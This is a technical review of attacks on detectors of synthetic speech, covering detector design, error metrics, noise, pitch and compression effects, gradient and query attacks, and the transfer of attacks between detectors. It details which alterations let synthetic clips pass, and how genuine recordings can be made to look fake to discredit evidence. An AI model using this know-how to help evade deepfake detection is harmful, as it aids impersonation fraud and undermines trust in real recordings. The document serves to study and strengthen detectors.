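# Noise, Pitch and Voice Changes as Attacks on Detectors of Synthetic Speech

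## How detectors of synthetic speech decide, and how their errors are counted

A detector of synthetic speech is a classifier that judges whether a person spoke the words in a recording or a machine produced them. Recordings of real people are called bona fide speech. Synthetic speech, which many papers label "spoof" or "fake", comes either from text-to-speech software, which turns written text into speech in a chosen voice, or from voice conversion software, which makes an existing recording sound like another speaker while keeping the words. The first detectors were built to protect automatic speaker verification, which a bank can use to recognise a caller's voice. Detecting fake audio in the media is now a separate task. The ASVspoof challenges, a public competition series for detectors, added such a task, without any speaker verification, in 2021 (*ASVspoof 2021*, 2021).

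An attacker can try to make a synthetic recording pass as real by adding noise or changing the pitch, speed or voice (an acoustic attack), or by rewording the script before synthesis (a linguistic attack). Whether this works depends on what the detector picks up in the signal and on where its operator has set the threshold between "real" and "synthetic".

### Where the traces come from

*Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical text-to-speech system into two parts. The first works out the speech sounds from the text, and the second generates the waveform. In many systems, the second part first predicts acoustic features every few milliseconds: the shape of the spectrum, the fundamental frequency (F0, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch), and how much of the sound is breath-like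 noise. A program called a vocoder then builds the waveform from these features.

The features mostly describe how much energy the voice has at each frequency. They contain little information about phase, the relative timing of the wave's components, so the vocoder has to generate its own phase, which may not match that of a human voice. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025) lists vocoder phase errors and high-frequency irregularities among the traces that detectors normally use. Tak, Patino and colleagues place the artefacts in particular frequency sub-bands in *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (2020). They also noticed occasional clicks in one voice conversion system and suspected phase faults there, but had not confirmed them.

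Synthesis can also leave a trace in pitch, on a longer time scale. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to predict a middling F0 curve, smoother than that of a person talking. *SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) draws on an earlier survey of 1,212 people, whose most common linguistic cue for recognising synthetic speech was prosody (tone, pitch and inflection), especially a "robotic" flatness. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019), however, describes a voice converter that replaces the speaker's spectral features but only rescales the F0 of the original human recording, so the output should keep a person's pitch movement.

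No single trace is common to all synthetic speech, and some traces are inaudible. Wang and colleagues' listeners could not tell certain synthetic clips from bona fide ones. Some generators are also much harder to detect than others. In *AASIST*, Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021) tested their detector on 13 generators and reported equal error rates (the error rate when both kinds of mistake are equally frequent) from 0.00% for a text-to-speech system built for mobile phones to 3.40% for a voice converter. The two hardest generators both worked from human recordings. This may be because less of the signal is machine-made, though two cases are weak evidence.

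### From waveform to verdict

Khan, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, describe the usual detector as a front end, which turns the waveform into features, and a back end, which classifies them. Sahidullah and colleagues write the classification as a test between two hypotheses. Given the features $X$ of a recording, the detector computes a score

$$\Lambda(X) = \log p(X \mid \text{bona fide}) - \log p(X \mid \text{synthetic})$$

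and passes the recording as bona fide if $\Lambda(X) \geq \theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold that somebody has chosen, normally on a separate set of development recordings. A score of 2, with natural logarithms, means that the features are about 7.4 times as likely under the model of bona fide speech as under the model of synthetic speech.

Neural detectors output two numbers, one per class, instead of using two explicit models, and the difference between the numbers serves as $\Lambda$. Some researchers use only the "bona fide" output as the score. In both cases a higher score means "more like a real person", and the threshold is still a separate decision. Many of these networks take an input of fixed length, about four seconds, so the software crops longer recordings and repeats shorter ones.

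### The detectors in the experiments

RawNet2 works on the raw waveform. Its first layer is a bank of band-pass filters, convolutional layers extract patterns from the filtered signal, and a recurrent layer condenses the sequence into a single vector for classification. Tak and colleagues fixed the filters in advance because their training data came from only six generators, and learned filters overfitted to those six. RawNet2 did worse overall than a much simpler baseline, but far better on the one voice converter whose speech most other systems had failed to detect.

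AASIST starts from a similar encoder but treats the result as a map of frequency against time. It builds two graphs from the map, one whose nodes represent frequency regions and one whose nodes represent stretches of time. Attention layers learn how much the nodes in each graph matter to one another, and a joint graph then links the two sets, so that a fault spread over both frequency and time can affect the output. The network also drops the lowest-scoring nodes, and *SpAArSIST* (2026) describes this as concentrating processing on the most suspicious parts of the signal. Jung and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.83% for the best of three training runs and 1.13% on average. Its predecessor's rate ranged from 1.19% to 2.06% when only the random seed changed, which is a reason to ignore small gaps between detectors.

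Another family of detectors uses a front end from speech recognition. Encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech. Training wav2vec 2.0 involves masking parts of the signal and having the network pick the right content from a set of distractors. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, put such an encoder, pretrained on bona fide speech in 128 languages, in front of AASIST and fine-tuned the combined system. On test clips that had passed through telephone codecs, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, the equal error rate was 0.82%, compared with 7.65% for the ordinary front end. They concede that comparisons with most published systems are unfair because their system used far more data. Sen and colleagues use a lighter design, with a small classification layer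 on top of WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 or a third encoder, MMS, and compare frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones.

The newest detectors are audio language models, which are language models that take sound as input. *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) treats detection as question answering, in which the model gets a clip and a question and replies. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought*, also include measured acoustic features in the prompt, to base the model's reasoning on evidence. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned five open models and had them give either a verdict alone or their reasons followed by a verdict. Gemma-3n reached 99.89% accuracy without reasons and 95.63% with them, while AASIST-2, for which they cite the wav2vec 2.0 system above, reached 99.58%.

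These models are appealing because their output includes an explanation, but the explanation warrants some caution. The best of the five models averaged 49.4% correct on separate questions about audible properties such as speed or breathing. A model that outputs "real" or "fake" also has no visible threshold, although a score can be computed from the probabilities it assigns to the two words, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

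### ASVspoof 2019 and the newer benchmarks

Most of these detectors were trained on the same data, the "logical access" part of ASVspoof 2019, which concerns synthetic speech. It draws on English recordings of 107 speakers, made in a chamber that suppresses echoes. Wang and colleagues divided the speakers into three non-overlapping groups.

| Part | Bona fide clips | Synthetic clips | Generators |
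|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 |
| Development | 2,548 | 22,296 | the same 6 |
| Evaluation | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13, of which 11 new |

The new generators test whether a detector can detect speech from synthesis methods absent from its training. (ASVspoof papers call each generator an "attack", whereas this report uses the word for an alteration made to change a verdict.) In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report entries from 62 teams, with top systems well ahead of the organisers' baselines. But the clips are clean, so a detector trained only on them has had no noisy bona fide speech to learn from and may treat noise itself as a sign that speech is bona fide or that it is synthetic.

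The dataset is still in regular use. *Two Views, One Truth* (2025) trains mainly on it, and Nguyen and colleagues (2026) both train and test on it. But it is too old and too easy to show how good today's detectors are. ASVspoof 2021 added telephone transmission and compression. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) moved to crowdsourced recordings from many more speakers in varied acoustic conditions, and included adversarial attacks for the first time. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), its organisers also ran both genuine and synthetic speech through audio codecs, so detectors cannot identify a synthetic clip from signs of compression alone.

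*SpeechFake* (2025) is a large dataset of speech from recent generators, with 1.95 million synthetic clips in one of its parts. Detectors trained on a single generator performed well on that generator but inconsistently on others. The broadest benchmark is *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a leaderboard that launched with 14 test sets, 12 open detectors and 3 proprietary ones. Many of those detectors had high error rates on audio unlike their training data. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) uses this leaderboard as its main benchmark but notes that its training data include the official training portions of some of the test sets.

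### The two errors and the rates built on them

A detector can be wrong in two directions. It can pass a synthetic clip as bona fide, a false acceptance, or call a bona fide clip synthetic, a false rejection. At a threshold $\theta$ the rates are

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{synthetic clips scoring } \theta \text{ or more}}{\text{all synthetic clips}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{bona fide clips scoring below } \theta}{\text{all bona fide clips}}$$

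Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The right balance depends on the use. For a bank, a false acceptance may let an impostor into an account, while a false rejection locks out a customer. In a courtroom, a false rejection could discredit a genuine recording.

The equal error rate measures how well a detector's scores separate the two classes, without anyone having to choose a threshold. It is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. A detector in use can have a different threshold.

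Accuracy is easier to understand, but also easier to misread when most clips belong to one class. In the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019, about nine in ten clips are synthetic, so a program that labelled every clip synthetic would be 89.7% accurate. Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.86% for RawNet2 on ASVspoof 2019. Its F1 score for the bona fide (real) class is 68.82%. This score combines the share of clips the detector labels real that are in fact real with the share of all real clips that it labels correctly.

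Studies of attacks often add another figure:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{initially correct verdicts that the attack turns wrong}}{\text{initially correct verdicts}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 synthetic clips before an attack and 380 after it. The attack success rate is (950 − 380) / 950 = 60%. The false acceptance rate on the same clips rises from 5% to 62%.

The subtraction assumes that all 380 clips were among the original 950. If the detector had missed 20 of them at first, the attack overturned 590 correct verdicts, and the rate is 62%. The rate can be more seriously misleading when the detector caught few clips to begin with. If a detector catches 40 clips in 1,000 and loses 38 of them under attack, the success rate is 95%, though the attack changed the verdict on only 38 clips. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the detector's original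 accuracy, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

### Fixed and reset thresholds

All these rates except the equal error rate depend on a chosen threshold. Researchers who alter recordings can keep the threshold they set on clean audio or find a new one on the altered audio. They also choose whether to alter only the synthetic clips or the bona fide ones as well. Ten invented clips illustrate how much these choices affect the results. In this example, the detector accepts as bona fide any clip that scores 4 or more.

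| Condition | Bona fide scores | Synthetic scores | Errors at the old threshold, 4 | Errors at a reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | none | none |
| Only synthetic clips altered, scores rise by 4 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3 of 5 synthetic clips pass | at 6: 1 of 5 in each class |
| Both classes altered, scores rise by 4 | 14, 13, 12, 11, 9 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3 of 5 synthetic clips pass | at 8: none |
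| Both classes altered, scores fall by 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 | −2, −3, −4, −5, −6 | 2 of 5 bona fide clips rejected | at 0: none |

In the third row, the alteration moves every score by the same amount, so the classes stay as far apart as before. The attack success rate is 60% at the old threshold, but the equal error rate is 0% when the threshold is reset. Both figures are correct. An operator can use the fixed-threshold figure to see what happens when altered audio arrives unannounced, while the equal error rate shows a researcher whether the scores still separate the classes. Finding the reset threshold requires altered clips with known labels, which an operator under attack does not have.

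The last row shows how a study can miss harm by altering only synthetic clips. Lower scores for those clips mean fewer false acceptances, so the alteration looks harmless or even helpful to the detector. Experimenters can see the harm to real people whose recordings went through the same change only if they alter bona fide speech too. Altering only synthetic clips is a fair model of a forger who doctors a file, but a poor model of background noise on a phone line, which also affects honest callers.

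Two studies of altered speech differ both in which clips they alter and in how they set the threshold. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLAD*, alter only the synthetic clips and, for most of their results, keep the threshold that gave the equal error rate on unaltered audio, so the false rejection rate at that threshold cannot change. AASIST accepted fewer synthetic clips with noise than without, and Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the detector treats noisy audio as a potential fake. If so, it would also be more likely to reject noisy bona fide speech, which their design leaves out. Sen and colleagues add noise to both classes, recompute the equal error rate at each noise level, and find that noisy bona fide speech is often classed as fake. Subtracting a false acceptance rate in the first study from an equal error rate in the second, or the reverse, gives no meaningful result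 because the two rates measure different things.

The same choice arises in benchmarks that involve no attack. Speech DF Arena merges the scores from all its test sets, applies one threshold, and ranks detectors by the pooled result. It also publishes the average of the results from the individual sets, each calculated with its own threshold. A detector whose scores shift up on one dataset and down on another can have an excellent average but a poor pooled result, which is closer to what a user with a single threshold would get.

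## What makes an altered recording an attack

Nguyen and colleagues write an attack on a recording $X$ as a function:

$$X' = \mathrm{Adv}(X, \theta)$$

Adv is the type of change, acoustic or linguistic, and $\theta$ stands for its settings here, not for the detector's threshold as in the previous section. These settings might be the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, the power of the speech relative to that of the added noise), the pitch variance (how widely the pitch moves within an utterance) or the voice profile (the speaker identity given to the recording). The notation suits added noise, which a program can apply by computing $X'$ directly from $X$, better than a change of wording, which requires the attacker to make a new recording with the text-to-speech software.

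The formula sets no condition for success. A sensible condition is that the detector is right about $X$ and wrong about $X'$, and that $X'$ still serves the attacker's purpose. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes both parts in its definition of an attack on detectors of synthetic singing. The verdict must change to "bona fide", and the song must still sound like the same song.

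Purpose also separates an attack from ordinary processing, because phone apps and websites make many of the same changes to innocent recordings. Compression shows how much ordinary processing alone can disturb detectors. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested seven detectors on speech compressed in common formats (MP3, AAC and Opus) and with neural codecs, networks that encode speech compactly and then rebuild the waveform. On ASVspoof 2019, AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the original files, 0.91% after common compression at 96 kilobits per second, and 13.13% at 12. Its average over seven neural codecs was 7.54%. The equal error rate of another detector, XLS-R-2B, rose from 0.15% to 15.72% at 12 kilobits per second and to 30.23% with neural codecs. Its training data had included real speech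 rebuilt by codecs and labelled as fake, so it had probably learned to treat codec traces as signs of synthesis. An attack that raises AASIST's equal error rate by less than about 12 points therefore disrupts it no more than heavy compression does.

### Fixed effects, searches and gradients

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for three procedures that have little in common beyond their aim.

The simplest attack applies a fixed, everyday transformation without consulting the detector. Wu and colleagues tried seven, including volume changes, fades and echoes. One shape of fade raised AASIST's false acceptance rate, the share of synthetic clips it accepted as real, from 0.83% to 31.2%. Turning the volume down to a tenth raised RawNet2's rate from 4.6% to about 37%. Echoes lowered AASIST's rate to 0.23% or less.

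An attacker who can submit recordings to the detector can instead search for a change that works. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, used a program that makes a small random change to the waveform, keeps it if the score moves towards "real", tries the opposite change if it does not, and repeats until the clip passes or the queries run out. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, allowed up to 300 attempts per clip, 100 in each of three modes, and stopped at the first success. Counting a clip as a success if any attempt worked, their success rate was 96.3% against RawNet2 and 87.0% against the most resistant of three detectors. These rates are not comparable with Wu and colleagues' figures, which come from a single setting applied to every clip.

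The third procedure requires the detector's network and weights, and for this reason researchers call it a white-box attack. In training, gradients tell the software how to change each weight to reduce the error. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how to change each sample of the waveform to increase it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$X' = X + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X, y)\right)$$

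Here $J$ is the detector's loss on the recording, $y$ is the true label, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each sample. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 is a thousandth of the maximum amplitude. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the result back within a permitted distance of the original. A listener may hear faint background noise or nothing. Random noise of the same strength would affect the detector far less, because its samples do not all move the score in the same direction.

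An attacker who lacks the detector's weights can compute the noise on a substitute detector and hope it also works on the real one. Researchers call this transfer.

| Procedure | Knowledge needed | Cost per recording | Transfer to other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | None | One pass through audio software | No substitute needed, but the same effect can fool one detector and alert another |
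| Search with queries | The detector's verdicts, preferably its scores | Up to hundreds of queries or more | Moderate; better than gradient noise in one comparison |
| Gradient noise | The detector's weights, or a substitute | Around 50 gradient steps | Often weak, stronger with recent methods |

### Are simple manipulations the more realistic threat?

Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary edits such as fades count as attacks. Anyone can apply a fade without understanding machine learning or knowing anything about the detector, and doing so takes little computation. They say that optimised noise normally requires access to the full model, and that versions made without that access transfer poorly.

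Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, measured how attacks affect the detector they were made for and how well they transfer to other detectors. They attacked two small detectors, LCNN and SpecRNet, and the much larger RawNet3. Their weakest noise was imperceptible, judging by ratings from ten volunteers. At that level, PGD raised the equal error rate from 2.3% to 95.0% for LCNN, from 2.6% to 98.0% for SpecRNet, and from 1.8% to 31.0% for RawNet3. They altered both real and synthetic clips. A rate above 50% means that the detector ranks the two classes the wrong way round.

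Error rates were far lower when noise computed on one detector was used against another. Noise computed on SpecRNet gave LCNN an average equal error rate of 20.0%, and noise computed on LCNN gave SpecRNet 32.4%. Noise from these two small networks never raised RawNet3's rate above 12.7%, and the noise that one method computed on RawNet3 had practically no effect on either of them. Kawa and colleagues think that noise transfers best between networks of similar size, though three detectors are too few to establish this. Their results partly support Wu and colleagues on the difficulty of transfer, but a rise from about 2% to 20% or 30% would still make most detectors useless.

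Transfer has also improved since then. Liao and colleagues attribute weak transfer to noise that only crosses the substitute detector's boundary between "real" and "fake". Their method instead uses a general-purpose speech encoder as a reference for natural sound and moves the recording away from the features that a fine-tuned detector associates with synthesis. They report success rates 13% higher than earlier methods on unseen detectors with familiar kinds of data, and 36% higher in a cross-task test. These tests used singing, which may behave differently from speech. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) builds the attack into the synthesiser by training its vocoder to produce speech that detectors misjudge, so the attacker has nothing to add afterwards. Training against several detectors at once improved transfer, and in one test the detector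 flagged only 7.3% of synthetic tracks while still recognising 94.6% of real ones.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) compared simple and optimised attacks by testing twelve detectors on five datasets against four fixed alterations (pitch shifting, filtering, added noise and coarser digital resolution) and four gradient methods. Their main measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random synthetic clip as more likely to be synthetic than a random bona fide one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the six detectors that work on the raw waveform, the average was 0.75 before any attack and between 0.52 and 0.60 under the fixed alterations. Two of the gradient methods, FGSM and PGD, lowered it to 0.35 and 0.09. The other two, which look for the smallest change that flips the detector's decision, lowered it to 0.51 and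 0.55, so they were about as effective as the fixed alterations.

The six spectrogram detectors' area under the ROC curve fell from 0.86 to between 0.43 and 0.50 under fixed alterations and to about 0.36 under gradient methods, but these results are less reliable. One combines an area of 0.54 with an equal error rate of 23%, which is impossible because an equal error rate that low requires an area of at least 0.59. Several other pairs are impossible for the same reason. The detectors were also weak before any attack. On the newest ASVspoof data, the waveform detectors averaged an equal error rate of 43%.

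Still, the results for waveform detectors suggest that plain processing can bring a mediocre detector close to guessing, and that an attacker needs the weights to push its accuracy well below chance. This supports Wu and colleagues' view when the detector is a closed commercial product and the forger is an amateur. Their view is much less convincing for RawNet2 or AASIST, whose weights anyone can download, as Wu and colleagues did. Computation is not much of an obstacle either, since gradient attacks reached their maximum success after 50 steps in Liu and colleagues' tests.

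Liu and colleagues also show how the balance changes with access. Depending on the step size, their gradient attacks got 60% to 100% of ASVspoof 2019 clips past the detectors, and almost all clips from two datasets made with synthesis systems absent from training. Their query search got almost all of the ASVspoof clips past RawNet2 and about 60% past each of the other three detectors. It also transferred much better than gradient noise on those clips, perhaps because it made larger changes. They count clips that would have passed even unaltered as successes, so part of the near-perfect result on unfamiliar data may come from detectors that were already failing. They recommend limiting how many queries a user can make, which hinders a query search but does not prevent an attack that uses a fade.

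### The words and the speaker have to survive

Adding heavy static to a forged recording may get it past a detector, but the recording is of little use if nobody can understand it or recognise the voice. Most studies therefore limit how much an alteration can damage the recording. Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) set the clearest limits in *Proteus*, which describes a program that tests the detector sold by their employer, Resemble AI. The program discards any altered recording that fails a check of its words or its speaker.

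For the words, the program transcribes the recording before and after the change with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and computes

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words replaced, $D$ the number lost, $I$ the number added, and $N$ the number of words in the original transcript. The rate has to stay below 0.15. A 20-word sentence can thus have two errors but not three. The measure treats all words alike, so losing "not" costs no more than losing "the".

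For the speaker, a network converts each recording into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the voice. The similarity of two voices is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{speaker similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Identical vectors score 1, and the program requires more than 0.80. Different networks produce different embeddings, so a limit of 0.80 may be stricter or looser in one study than in another.

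Neither check measures how good the recording sounds. Liu and colleagues measure this with ViSQOL, a program that compares an altered recording with the original and estimates the score from 1 to 5 that listeners would give the altered one. They treat anything above 3.0 as reasonable. Larger gradient steps lowered the score, so their attacker had to balance quality against success. Because ViSQOL measures distance from the original, it can also penalise a deliberate change of pitch or speed that a listener would find natural.

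Liu and colleagues also asked people whether the original and altered clips sounded like the same speaker. For PGD, the average ratings ranged from 0.967 to 1.000 out of 1. The ratings printed for the query search are identical to those for another gradient method, which looks like a copying error, so they are weak evidence of how well the search preserves the speaker's voice.

Kamel and colleagues tested identity more practically, by requiring their recordings to pass a speaker verification system as well as the detector. With one verification system, the success rate was 93.5% when the detector was RawNet2 but 66.5% when it was RawPC-Darts, which was harder to fool. Changes strong enough to fool RawPC-Darts also damaged the features that identified the speaker.

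Wu and colleagues left out pitch shifting because it might alter the speaker's identity or the content. Uddin and colleagues shifted pitch by up to 12 semitones (one octave) but checked audio quality only for a shift of one semitone. They used general measures of signal distortion, which do not test whether the words are still intelligible or the voice still sounds like the same speaker. Their average for pitch shifting therefore includes recordings that may no longer pass for the person they imitate.

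Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeePen* that an altered recording can count as an attack even when the change is audible. Background music does not make a recording less believable, and poor sound can support a claim that the recording came from a hidden microphone or an intercepted call. They add that clearly distorted recordings could flood human reviewers with false alarms until people stop trusting the detector.

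The last case is the only one in which the voice can be unrecognizable, and it is closer to sabotaging a service than to deceiving someone about a recording. An impersonation fails if the recording no longer sounds like the target, even if the detector passes it, though the detector's fault is still worth fixing. When software has heavily altered a real voice, the correct verdict is also in some doubt. Researchers keep the label "bona fide" because a person spoke the words, but an operator screening calls for disguised voices might well prefer the alarm.

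### Effects on academic and commercial detectors

*DeePen* has no quality check, but it covers a wider range of detectors than most studies. Müller and colleagues applied 17 effects, with random settings, to genuine and synthetic clips from ASVspoof 2019 and from MLAAD, a newer multilingual dataset. They tested six academic detectors and tabulated results for three anonymous commercial ones. They also mention a fourth commercial system, which tended to label even unaltered audio as synthetic. The table below shows the percentage of ASVspoof 2019 clips that detectors classified correctly under two of the effects. The academic detector labelled "wav2vec 2.0" combines that encoder with AASIST.

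| Detector | Clips | Unaltered | Background music | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | bona fide | 100 | 64 | 99 |
| | synthetic | 93 | 78 | 18 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | bona fide | 100 | 64 | 86 |
| | synthetic | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Commercial system I | bona fide | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| | synthetic | 99 | 78.5 | 69 |
| Commercial system II | bona fide | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| | synthetic | 96 | 80 | 57 |
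| Commercial system III | bona fide | 95 | 77 | 99 |
| | synthetic | 98 | 78 | 68 |

Music made the wav2vec 2.0 detector misclassify a third of real speakers as synthetic but hardly affected its accuracy on synthetic speech. In commercial systems I and II, music mainly reduced accuracy on synthetic speech and hardly affected accuracy on real speech. A forger can therefore apply an effect without knowing anything about the detector, but needs some knowledge of it to predict the result. Changes in pitch and speed reduced accuracy on real speech even more than music did, in both commercial and academic detectors.

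Some of the apparent damage is the kind of score shift described in the previous section. On MLAAD, the academic detector Raw PC-DARTS recognised 96% of unaltered synthetic clips but only 19% of unaltered bona fide ones. After high-pass filtering, it recognised 12% of the synthetic clips and 99% of the bona fide ones, because the filter had moved nearly all the scores to the "real" side of a fixed threshold. Retraining a detector on the 17 effects recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

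### Discrediting a genuine recording

*Proteus* automates this kind of testing and searches for combinations of effects. Its library has 35 effects in about 110 variants. The program tries each variant, keeps those that move the detector's score furthest in either direction, adds another effect to each, and repeats. The order of the effects matters. In one chain of three, the second effect moved the score by only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the third then moved it by 0.51. Testing one effect at a time would miss such interactions.

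Müller and colleagues ran the search on eight clips, four bona fide and four synthetic. It produced 17,405 candidate chains of two or three effects, and the quality check rejected 12,558 of them, or 72%. That is a reason to be cautious about studies that combine or intensify effects without such a check. Of the 4,847 chains that remained, the 100 that changed the score most all acted on bona fide clips. The strongest chain of two effects moved the score of a bona fide clip 0.99 towards "synthetic", almost the whole length of the scale.

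An attacker can discredit real evidence by altering a genuine recording so that a detector classifies it as fake. Suppose a politician is recorded making damaging remarks. A supporter could alter a copy while keeping the words and voice clear, circulate it, and cite the detector's result. Müller and colleagues link this to the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when people know that convincing fakes exist and so find denials plausible. The quality limits matter as much here as in impersonation, because the public must recognise the altered copy as the recording in question. The attack is weakest when someone can have the original file tested too, and most dangerous when only the altered copy survives or the detector's result for it spreads first.

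It is unclear why genuine speech is easier to attack. Müller and colleagues guess that heavy processing leaves artifacts similar to those of early text-to-speech systems, so the detector classifies damaged speech as synthetic. The finding rests on only four bona fide clips, which cannot represent human speech in general. The top 100 chains are also not 100 independent results, since many may share an effect or a clip. The paper does not report the largest shift on a synthetic clip, so the size of the gap between genuine and synthetic speech is unknown.

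Resemble AI was also testing its own product. It has good reason to look for real faults, because it uses the results to retrain the detector, but it chooses what to publish and withholds the exact settings, so outsiders cannot repeat the search. *DeePen* partly supports the findings, as many of its effects also reduced accuracy most on bona fide speech. The support is not fully independent, however, because Nicolas Müller is the first author of both papers and Piotr Kawa, the second author of *DeePen*, listed Resemble AI as one of his affiliations.

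## Noise added at a set signal-to-noise ratio

Researchers can specify noise more exactly than most alterations, because one number gives its level. But studies of its effects conflict. White noise at the same level let half the synthetic clips past one detector and made another harder to fool. One later study found most detectors robust to noise, while another found that its detectors failed. Differences in the noise, recordings and thresholds explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

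### Setting the level

The signal-to-noise ratio compares two powers, where the power of a recording is the average of its squared samples:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

$P_s$ is the power of the speech and $P_n$ is the power of the noise. The result is in decibels. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so 20 dB means the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise and ten times its amplitude. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

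To reach a target of $R$ decibels, a program multiplies the noise clip by a factor $a$ before adding it to the speech. This multiplies the power of the noise by $a^2$, so

$$R = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_s}{a^2 P_n} \quad \Rightarrow \quad a = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n} \cdot 10^{-R/10}}$$

PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, a ready-made function in a widely used machine-learning library, computes the factor this way.

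If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude (the square root of its power) of 0.1, the noise must have an amplitude of 0.1 × 10^(−20/20) = 0.01 at 20 dB and 0.1 × 10^(−15/20), or about 0.018, at 15 dB. If the original noise clip has an amplitude of 0.05, the factor $a$ is 0.2 for 20 dB and about 0.36 for 15 dB. Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by 5 dB more than triples the power of the noise.

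As a rough guide, *MixedTruth* (2026), a study of recordings that combine speech with background sound, describes speech as generally clear and easy to understand above an SNR of 20 dB, and distortion as relatively minor above 30 dB. It counts an altered recording as a valid evasion only if the SNR is at least 20 dB.

Some studies add noise of a fixed strength, regardless of how loud the speech is. *XMAD-Bench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. For speech with an amplitude of 0.1, these give SNRs of 20 dB and 0 dB. For a quiet recording with an amplitude of 0.03, the weaker noise gives an SNR of about 9.5 dB. On Romanian clips, the weaker noise was audible but did not affect a detector built on the speech recogniser Whisper. The stronger noise reduced the detector's performance but also made some words hard to make out. Comparing these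 results with those at a stated SNR requires knowing how loud the recordings were.

### What a single figure leaves out

Two studies can report the same SNR and add different amounts of noise, because recordings contain pauses. If someone talks for half of a recording and is silent for the rest, the power of the speech averaged over the whole file is half of what it is during the talking. A program that uses this average will add noise 3 dB weaker than a program that measures only the talking, so an SNR of 15 dB by the first method is 18 dB by the second. The International Telecommunication Union has a standard for measuring the level of the talking alone, *Objective measurement of active speech level* (2026), and some researchers follow it or do something similar. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022), for instance, uses software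 to find the speech in each clip and sets the noise level from that part only. The PyTorch formula uses the whole waveform.

When the added sound is short, the SNR while it lasts can also differ from the average over the clip. If a sneeze takes up a tenth of a clip and its average power over the whole clip gives an SNR of 20 dB, its power while it lasts is ten times that average. The SNR during the sneeze is then about 10 dB, and the other nine tenths of the clip has no added noise.

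Noises at the same signal-to-noise ratio can also have different spectra. White noise has equal power at every frequency. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 8 kHz, so half the power of white noise lies above 4 kHz, where most speech is weak. The noise can mask the high frequencies while the words stay clear. Pink noise has equal power in every octave, so it masks high frequencies less than white noise does, and brown noise masks them even less. Steady rain is fairly close to white noise, wind is mostly low-pitched, and a crowd of voices has roughly the spectrum of speech.

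*Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) measures how much this can matter. Its detector predicts each sample of the waveform from the previous 30 and classifies the prediction coefficients, which describe the shape of the spectrum. The table gives the detector's equal error rate, in per cent, after training on clean speech. All the noise is at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

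| Test data | No noise | White noise | Pink noise | Brown noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 5.97 | 63.51 | 11.85 | 11.87 |
| DiffSSD (recent diffusion-based generators) | 2.95 | 45.44 | 6.58 | 6.66 |
| Fake-or-Real (older open and commercial generators) | 0.56 | 52.89 | 46.40 | 46.98 |

On the first two datasets, white noise made the detector useless, and the other two kinds of noise roughly doubled its error rate. On Fake-or-Real, all three made it useless. More noise did not always raise the error rate. On ASVspoof 2019, the rate under white noise was 63.5% at 20 dB and fell to 42.2% at 5 dB, where the noise is louder, though that is still not far from guessing.

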